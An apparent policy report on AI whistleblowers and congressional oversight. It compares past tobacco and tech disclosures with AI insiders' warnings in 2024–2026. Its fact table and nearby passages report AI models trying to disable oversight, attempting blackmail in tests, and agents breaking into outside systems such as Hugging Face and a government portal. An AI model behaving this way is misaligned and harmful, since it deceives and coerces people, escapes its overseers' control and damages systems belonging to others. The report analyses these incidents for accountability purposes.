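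Audits and incident reports are plainly better than testimony for finding out what a model did. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors could see unredacted records and talk to staff, while a senator gets five minutes with someone who may never have read the logs. If Congress can pass only one set of duties, it should require audits and incident reports. But an audit can show that a company continued a test after a warning and not show why its leaders allowed it. A duty to testify would therefore be most useful if the hearing took place every year, a few weeks after the audit was published, and members already had the chief executive's signed list of incidents. After a serious incident, a signed written account within 60 days would be enough, and a committee that wanted more could still issue a subpoena.

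Trump has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI, as NDTV Profit noted, so any such law might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The House could achieve part of the law's aim on its own when it adopts its rules in January 2027. In 2009 it adopted a rule that required committees to hold hearings on waste and fraud at least every 120 days. A similar rule could require a committee to invite the heads of the largest AI developers every year. The rule would bind the committee, not the executives, but the chair could subpoena anyone who declined.

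## How earlier whistleblowers tested what executives had said

After a chief executive testifies, a committee still has to find out whether the answers are true. Since the 1990s, several former employees have helped by providing evidence from inside their companies about claims executives had made about their products or conduct. The first came from a tobacco company, and later ones came from Facebook and Twitter.

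### The tobacco hearing of April 1994

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified by invitation before a House health subcommittee. Its chairman, the California Democrat Henry Waxman, put them under oath, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then asked each man in turn whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Six said what they believed, in answers such as "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definitions of addiction because they caused no intoxication. Wyden was short of time, so he counted this as a no and moved on, according to the exchange reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998).

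William Campbell of Philip Morris had been less careful in his opening statement, telling the subcommittee flatly that smoking was not addictive. He argued that nobody calls coffee drinkers drug addicts, and that 40 million Americans had quit smoking.

Several members also pressed for the companies' research, and the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over animal studies and internal memos, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. When Johnston refused to provide trade secrets, he was threatened with a subpoena.

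Other documents became public without the companies' help. Merrell Williams had worked as a paralegal for a law firm that was sorting papers for Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker. *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, says he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. Within days of the hearing, members of Congress and reporters had Brown & Williamson papers that appeared to contradict the testimony, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Williams faced a lawsuit for taking the papers.

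### What Jeffrey Wigand added

Jeffrey Wigand had run research at Brown & Williamson for four years when the company fired him in March 1993. According to his *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), the company sued him in September 1993 for telling a colleague his salary, and stopped his severance pay and his family's health insurance. One of his daughters was seriously ill. To get the insurance back, he signed a new agreement that barred him from discussing the company's inner workings unless one of its lawyers was present or had vetted his words.

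This agreement made it very hard for Congress to get information from him. When congressional staff contacted him in early 1994, he told them he would need a subpoena and reported the contact to Brown & Williamson, as the agreement required. He then received two anonymous phone calls threatening his daughters. In April he watched his former boss, Thomas Sandefur, swear that nicotine was not addictive. In May he began talking secretly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which knew him by the code name "Research".

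To regulate cigarettes as drug products, the FDA had to show that the companies intended nicotine to affect the body, former commissioner David Kessler explained (*United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, 2004). Evidence that a company had deliberately raised nicotine levels would help. On 3 May 1994, Brown & Williamson executives told the agency that breeding a high-nicotine plant was not feasible. Kessler then got a tip from a source called "Research" to check patents filed abroad, he recalled in CancerNetwork's *Dr. Kessler Talks About His Fight Against Tobacco Industry*. On 17 May, an FDA librarian found a Brown & Williamson filing in Portuguese for a tobacco plant with at least 6% nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). When the FDA confronted the company in June, it admitted that it had bred the plant, the Roanoke Times reported. The company maintained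 that the plant was a blending tool and not a way to hook smokers.

Wigand's tip led to a better result than the hearing had. The executives could defend their opinions about addiction indefinitely, but whether Brown & Williamson had bred the plant was a factual question that could be checked.

No whistleblower law protected Wigand when he spoke out. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but CBS shelved it that October after Brown & Williamson threatened to sue. The company then sued Wigand for theft of trade secrets, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier to discredit him. In November he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry that Sandefur had lied to Congress, although a Kentucky court had threatened him with contempt if he gave evidence. By June 1997 his marriage had collapsed and he was earning $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher,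 a tenth of his old salary, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit that month because state attorneys general refused to settle their own cases otherwise.

### Why prosecutors abandoned the perjury case

Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts congressman and former prosecutor, sent the attorney general a long memo asking for a criminal investigation of the testimony. His letter, which PBS has published, led to a preliminary inquiry that grew into a task force of more than a dozen lawyers and as many FBI agents.

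Wyden had asked the executives only what they believed. Bergman and Zill reported that the task force dropped the perjury charge because it is so hard to prosecute someone for a "belief". Yeaman's memo proved what a company lawyer had thought in 1963, but Sandefur could have said that he had never read it or that he disagreed with it. The witnesses could also have disputed what "addictive" meant. The US Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive in his first major report on smoking, in 1964, and the office did so only in 1988.

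Wyden would have done better to ask whether anyone at the company had ever written that nicotine was addictive, and to demand copies. A senator would make the same mistake by asking Altman whether he believes a model is safe instead of which safety tests it failed.

Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013) notes that prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare. The task force turned to what the companies had told the FDA, but the Justice Department had won only one misdemeanour conviction when it closed the five-year criminal inquiry in September 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999). The conviction was of DNA Plant Technology, a small Californian biotechnology firm that prosecutors had accused of conspiring with Brown & Williamson over the high-nicotine plant.

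The civil cases went better. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion, a settlement that Wigand's evidence helped bring about, according to The Independent. The federal government sued the next year, alleging that the companies had denied nicotine was addictive when they knew it was (Department of Justice, *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs*, 1999). R.J. Reynolds said the suit had no basis. Oncology News International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported that a federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, though an earlier appeal ruling severely limited the penalties she could impose. Nobody proved that any of the seven executives had committed perjury.

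### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In March 2021 a House member asked Mark Zuckerberg about his products' effect on children's mental health. He answered that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. That August Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked him in a letter whether Facebook's own research had found harm to young people. The company replied in an unsworn letter that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much, and it did not provide the research.

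Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, had copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network. They included studies in which teenage girls described how Instagram, which Facebook owns, affected them. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Haugen used several channels at once, with the help of lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, and gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. Because the complaints accused Facebook of misleading its shareholders, the securities laws that protect whistleblowers covered her. On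 5 October she testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee.

Facebook disputed what the documents meant but did not deny that they were real. It pointed out that the "one in three" figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues, not to all teenage girls, and that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, such as loneliness, girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. These objections were fair, and because the studies asked teenagers how they felt, they could not establish that Instagram had caused the problems. But Facebook could have raised all of this in August, when the senators asked for the research.

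The company also attacked Haugen's standing as a witness, saying she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had testified repeatedly that she did not work on the subject the senators were asking about. The attack would have been much more effective if she had offered only her opinion, but the senators could read the research themselves.

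Facebook's head of safety promised senators that the company would not retaliate against Haugen for speaking to Congress, and it never sued her. It had already paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. In October 2023 dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, alleging that it had harmed young users and misled the public about it. At the federal level, the SEC announced no case based on her complaints in the four years after her testimony, and a children's online safety bill passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but did not pass the House.

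### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. Twitter fired him in January 2022, soon after he complained that colleagues had given the board a misleading picture of the company's security.

Zatko challenged claims Twitter had made to regulators, its board and investors, not sworn testimony to Congress. The most important was a promise to run a comprehensive security programme, which Twitter made in 2011 to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2022 Zatko told the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department that Twitter had never complied. He alleged that about half the company's servers ran outdated software, that thousands of employees had access to sensitive systems, and that the Indian government had forced Twitter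 to hire one of its agents.

Whistleblower Aid represented him too, and the complaint became public on 23 August. Three weeks later he repeated his main claims under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee had also invited Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, but he declined, so nobody was there to answer the detailed accusation. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, Agrawal said that appearing might harm Twitter's lawsuit against Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company.

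Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account inconsistent and inaccurate. It said it used background checks and monitoring to control access to data. Musk cited the complaint in his lawsuit but bought Twitter that October. Neither the FTC nor the SEC announced a penalty over Zatko's allegations in the three years after the hearing, so most remain unproven.

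Zatko's severance settlement is the part of the case most relevant to other employees. In June 2022 Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million, and he agreed not to speak publicly about his time there or disparage the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the agreement made exceptions for congressional hearings and government whistleblower complaints.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

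Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on global policy at Facebook until the company fired her in 2017. She later disputed statements including Zuckerberg's written answers to senators in 2018, after his April testimony. He wrote that because China blocked Facebook, the company could not know exactly how the Chinese government would apply its content rules.

Wynn-Williams alleged that Facebook had in fact worked closely with Chinese officials to get into the country. In April 2024 she filed a complaint with the SEC, supported by internal documents. She alleged that the company had developed censorship tools for China and had considered giving the authorities access to users' data. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025.

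Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. When she left the company, she had signed an agreement not to disparage it. The day after publication, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller, probably helped by the publicity.

On 9 April she testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. She said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI from 2015. Hawley said that Meta had threatened her with $50,000 in damages for each public mention of Facebook, even if what she said was true. The hearing let her speak publicly at a time when a book interview could have cost her a great deal of money.

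Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". It said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for years, that it did not operate its services there, and that it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. The *New York Times* had reported on a censorship tool in 2016, so that part of her testimony was not new. By the time she testified, the SEC had announced no action on her complaint, and the usual five-year limit on prosecution had expired for anything Zuckerberg wrote to senators in 2018.

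### When companies stop writing things down

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told another Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children who used its virtual-reality products. They were part of a group of current and former employees who had sent documents to Congress through Whistleblower Aid. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes.

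The group alleged that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun screening sensitive research and sometimes blocking it. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they relied on a few selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Those approvals do not show whether lawyers stopped or altered other studies.

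The allegation resembles Wigand's account of a 1989 meeting where tobacco scientists discussed safer cigarettes. The minutes ran to twelve pages, and a company lawyer who had not attended cut them to two and a half. If a company responds to a leak by recording less, later whistleblowers and committees have less to disclose or subpoena. An AI developer might have a similar incentive to run fewer tests, or to avoid writing down the worst results.

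### What made disclosures effective

| Insider | Main evidence | Agency and its powers | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigand, 1994 | Inside knowledge, alongside a patent and papers leaked by others | FDA, whose authority over tobacco was in dispute | Already investigating, but its chairman lost his post within a year |
| Haugen, 2021 | Facebook's own research | SEC, which could act if Facebook misled investors | Had already asked for the research |
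| Zatko, 2022 | His own security reports and supporting records | FTC, which could enforce its 2011 settlement | Held a hearing three weeks after the complaint became public |
| Wynn-Williams, 2025 | Internal papers on China from 2017 or earlier | SEC, which could act if Facebook misled investors | Held a hearing a month after her book appeared |

The whistleblowers' documents mattered most. Without them, Haugen would have had little to offer on teenage mental health, which she had not worked on. But documents are often hard to interpret. Wigand could explain the tobacco papers to prosecutors because he had worked with the people who wrote them. A committee investigating an AI incident would similarly want both the test transcripts and someone who could explain them.

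The insiders also needed an agency that could act on what they reported. The FDA had claimed authority to regulate tobacco, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. Haugen and Wynn-Williams went to the SEC, which does not regulate children's mental health or censorship in China, so they had to present these problems as deception of investors. Zatko was in a stronger position because Twitter had made a specific promise to the FTC.

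AI safety disclosures are weakest when they concern future harm. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may believe, perhaps correctly, that a model now in training will be impossible to control in two years. But training such a model may break no law, no US agency clearly has the job of stopping it, and the company can truthfully reply that nothing has happened yet. Disclosures about past events are easier to act on. If an engineer can show that a model broke into another company's computers, or that executives told investors about safety checks that never took place, existing law may already cover it.

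Lawyers helped whistleblowers mainly with timing. Haugen and Zatko filed complaints with federal agencies before the public knew their names, which gave them some legal protection when their employers responded. Wigand could not find a lawyer in Kentucky willing to oppose Brown & Williamson even over his severance, so he negotiated alone, and later signed the agreement that kept him from speaking freely to Congress. AI employees can hire the same kind of lawyers as Haugen, but those lawyers have fewer legal protections to rely on when the danger is only a forecast.

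A committee also has to be ready to use the information. Blumenthal and Blackburn could use Haugen's documents immediately because Facebook had refused to give them the research only weeks earlier. Waxman had less time because Republicans won the House in November 1994. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris factory, took over the full committee and did not continue the investigation. Pressure from the lawsuits eventually brought the industry back before Bliley's committee, which questioned a new group of tobacco chief executives under oath in January 1998. Several conceded that nicotine was addictive or that smoking damaged health, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026).

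## AI employees who have raised safety concerns since 2024

AI employees who have spoken out since 2024 have more often warned about future risks, whereas Wigand and Haugen could contradict their companies because they had evidence of past events. Legislators can use both evidence and warnings, but in different ways, so it helps to sort each person's statements into facts that can be checked against a record, accounts of how a company behaved, and opinions about future risk.

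The main cases involve insiders who published a text, testified or made a statement in their own names. This leaves out people who spoke to reporters anonymously or went only to a government agency.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

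Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were still legal. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

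- no agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and no punishing critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

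Companies would find the last principle the hardest to accept, because an employee could decide alone that the other processes had failed. The signatories partly conceded this, agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

The letter's claim about the agreements was the easiest to check, since anyone with a copy of one could verify it. The signatories listed risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and pointed out that AI companies had acknowledged these risks themselves. They did not describe a particular warning that a company had ignored.

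Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares rather than sign an exit agreement, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the tests had used the model, then investigated and confirmed that they had. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the newspaper's report on the insiders in a letter to Altman.

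### Saunders and Toner before the Senate

William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified on 17 September 2024 at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on insiders' views of AI. Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and the four witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. His most serious factual claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) was that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and did not say who had reported the problem. But OpenAI's security records should show whether he was right, so a senator could have asked for them.

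He also said that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of the model reached a gold-medal score only when it was allowed 10,000 attempts per problem. Under the competition's limit of 50, it scored about as well as the median contestant.

Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He said the leaders of its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control very advanced AI, resigned after struggling to get resources. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, had written much the same when he left in May. Saunders said AI able to do most economically valuable work could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. Because he said only that this was plausible, he would not be proved wrong if such AI had not arrived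 by September 2027.

Toner was on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. She could have told senators about particular decisions, but most of *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) is about the industry as a whole. She wrote that in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, and that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She named no product, date or decision to support either statement.

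Two months earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The report supports Toner's general point and gives a committee a specific case to ask about.

Toner's testimony was more useful on policy. She recommended outside audits, because without them legislators have to rely on what companies say about themselves. She and Saunders both asked Congress to protect AI employees who raise concerns, and Saunders added that insiders needed a clear point of contact.

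### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. TechSpot reported that she had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman had announced the previous October. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firing in February.

OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her over sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

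Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed her, but they disagree about why. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety. They treat the case as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing insiders, though they concede that retaliation would be almost impossible to prove. The timing is suspicious, but it would also be consistent with a dismissal over a genuine complaint from a colleague that month.

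A court or committee could learn more about why Beiermeister was fired from the dates of her objection, the colleague's complaint and OpenAI's decision to dismiss her. OpenAI's tests of its age checks would help show whether her safety concerns were justified, regardless of why she was fired.

### Coxon, Benton and Engels

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted a thread on X that got more than 150 million views within two days. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade.

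Most of Coxon's thread was forecast or judgement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted him as expecting "superhuman systems" soon, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that, by his account, OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it was fake.

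In an interview with Axios the next day, Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore a judgement about whether anyone should be building such systems at this pace, rather than an accusation of a particular failure at Anthropic.

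Two other researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind's, explained their departures that week. Both had left in August, before Coxon's post, although news reports described the three departures as a wave of resignations. Benton and Engels both went to METR, whose staff had helped to review the Hugging Face attack.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's. These are an insider's judgements, and he gave no internal figures for spending or staff.

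In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits* (2026), he also wrote that the public had found out about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents reached the open internet. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which supports his claim.

Engels wrote that there was a "terrifying chance" of AI systems causing immense harm within five years, though he said he did not know the exact probability. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He wanted companies to slow down until researchers could tell how far current systems shared human aims. He made no allegation against Google DeepMind in his post and said he had enjoyed working there.

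### Why it matters that Coxon gave an opinion

Headlines called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports him saying that he was not revealing company secrets, only saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, as agreeing that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle".

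The distinction affects his legal position. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only for protected disclosures, which are reports whose content, recipient and author meet the law's conditions. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety usually fall outside them. Coxon did not accuse anyone of breaking a law, and he addressed the public rather than an agency. An employee who posted the same thread and stayed at the company would probably have had little protection against being fired for it.

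An opinion gives a company less to sue over. Coxon says he revealed no secrets, so Anthropic would have had trouble accusing him of breaching confidentiality. A researcher who published test transcripts to support the same warning would have given legislators much better evidence but taken a much greater legal risk.

Coxon wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear privately. This claim could have become a more conventional disclosure. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the SEC might have been interested if the company's executives had privately described a serious danger that they played down to investors. But Coxon did not name an executive or describe a conversation, so the agency would have had little to investigate.

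His thread is mainly useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Legislators can reasonably give those beliefs some weight, because insiders see models before anyone else does. But legislators cannot check a forecast about 2030 against a document, as the senators could check Facebook's statements against Haugen's research. Insiders have also been wrong before. The writer Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself uncontrollably.

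### His colleagues' support and the charge of hype

Several colleagues quickly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Mint reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Legislators should probably pay more attention to the missing plan than to the percentage, because Hubinger was in a position to know whether Anthropic had a plan, his employer had no obvious reason to want him to say it didn't, and a committee could ask Amodei whether he was right.

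Hubinger also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was concerned about future systems, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Much of the alarmed coverage left out this distinction.

Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees of AI developers tend to be more worried than junior ones. He also said that many staff desperately wanted to slow down, and pointed to an open letter he had signed. The letter, which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

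All this makes it very likely that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately. It is weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because these people are not independent of one another. They have often read the same books and worked in the same teams. Benton and Coxon competed in the same British mathematics team as teenagers, and Hubinger used to manage Benton.

Some AI enthusiasts saw Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot, promoted by people in the effective altruism movement, to win regulations that would suit the largest companies. The movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, has links to some funders of AI safety groups. Coxon said that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Some of them later publicised his statements. This involved some coordination, but it does not show that his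 warning was insincere.

Others suspect that talk of dangerous AI is a way to advertise powerful products. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, giving them up, though he still holds a stake in OpenAI. Benton replied to the suspicion that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

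The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a better criticism, accusing Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Forlini agreed that Coxon had given regulators nothing easy to act on, but thought he might have made it easier for other researchers to speak out. Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

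Coxon's warning spread further than similar ones by Leike and Mrinank Sharma, but he did not have better evidence than they did, so the size of his audience does not settle the argument. Lichtenberg points out that Leike's warning in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that the one by Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about a million. Coxon posted after the Hugging Face attack and after public opinion had turned against data centres.

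### What Congress did

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of the post, though congressional leaders showed little urgency. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a temporary select committee on AI.

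Several members of Congress cited Coxon in support of bills they already had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for his AI Kill Switch Act. Coxon himself doubted that a kill switch would work for long. He told NBC that Congress should insist that AI companies regulate themselves while it worked out a lasting framework. Although he had just called two of the companies irresponsible, he thought their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down.

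Speaker Mike Johnson said that the issue of AI was "not one that we can rush into" and that he would summon the companies to one big meeting. The House had only four working days left before the election. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI within two days of Coxon's post, and Scripps News reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to Coxon. But Hawley's questions and document requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, because those left records that OpenAI could hand over and Coxon had not mentioned any.

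By 4 December there was no public sign that Congress had passed the kill switch bill, the proposed pause or any other binding limit on advanced AI. Many Democrats had said in September that they would take up the subject in 2027 if they won. The post put AI higher on their agenda, but the bills they had ready came mostly from earlier work.

### How the public learned the main facts

The table covers 18 facts that became public between May 2024 and October 2026. Each is about something an AI company or a model did, attracted wide attention, and is specific enough to check. The table excludes forecasts. The channel is whoever first told the public, and "outside tester" includes independent researchers.

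| Made public | Fact | Channel | What insiders contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements threatened leavers' vested shares | Journalist | Accounts and documents |
| June 2024 | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without the safety board's approval | Insider | Kokotajlo's account, which Microsoft later confirmed |
| July 2024 | A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 | Journalist | Anonymous accounts |
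| July 2024 | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week | Journalist | Anonymous accounts |
| September 2024 | Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Insider | Saunders's testimony, unconfirmed |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to disable its oversight in tests | Outside tester | None known |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a fictional test | Company | None known |
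| August 2025 | Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | Journalist | Probably the leak of the rules |
| November 2025 | Chinese hackers used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign | Company | None known |
| February 2026 | OpenAI had banned a future mass shooter without telling the police | Journalist | Anonymous accounts |
| July 2026 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Victim | None known |
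| July 2026 | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Company | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May | Company | None known |
| August 2026 | About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack | Outside tester | Interviews that OpenAI permitted |
| September 2026 | A Claude model had entered a fourth outside system in January | Company | None known |
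| September 2026 | OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May | Outside tester | None known |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model had entered Australia's Medicare portal | Victim, after OpenAI told it | None known |
| October 2026 | SpaceXAI considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable | Insider | Devin Kim's account, which the company would not discuss |

Only three of the 18 facts came directly from a named insider. Companies and journalists each supplied five, outside testers three and victims two. But the journalists seem to have relied on insiders for all five of theirs, so current and former employees probably contributed to eight.

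All eight concern what a company did, such as the contracts it used or the time it allowed for testing. Insiders contributed much less to what the public knows about dangerous behaviour by models. Companies, testers and victims revealed every model intrusion in the table. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that outside researchers disclosed the RubyGems attack and Anthropic disclosed its own fourth incident within two days of each other in September.

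These numbers are rough and depend on which facts are chosen. For example, splitting the Hugging Face attack into more rows would make insiders look less important. The count cannot include confidential reports to regulators, prosecutors or congressional staff, which may never become public even when they prompt an investigation. It also cannot measure how often a company published something because it expected an employee to leak it.

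Whistleblowers have revealed more about AI companies' safety procedures and treatment of staff than about the most serious incidents. The clearest missed opportunity came in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed agents misbehaving. There is no public evidence that anyone on the team told an outsider before the attack in July. They may not have realised how serious the misbehaviour was, or may have thought that reporting it inside OpenAI was enough.

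## Confidentiality agreements and company reporting channels

An employee of an AI company who notices something dangerous can report it to the company or to someone outside it. Contracts can make employees lose a lot of money for reporting to an outsider. Reporting to the company helps only if it has a good system for handling such reports, and several leading AI companies have not published theirs.

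### How the contracts combine

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company, even when the criticism relies on public facts. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's property) over several years, and some contracts have let the company cancel shares that had already vested. A compulsory arbitration clause keeps disputes out of court.

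Suppose an engineer resigns because she thinks her company skipped a safety test. Her non-disclosure agreement stops her from publishing the test plan. She could still call the company irresponsible, as Jacob Coxon did, unless she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement. If the company can cancel $1 million of her shares, it can punish her without suing her or proving that she did any harm. She would have to challenge the cancellation, probably before an arbitrator, with no jury and usually no public record. Her former colleagues might never find out whether the company had the right to cancel her shares, so they would have to assume it did.

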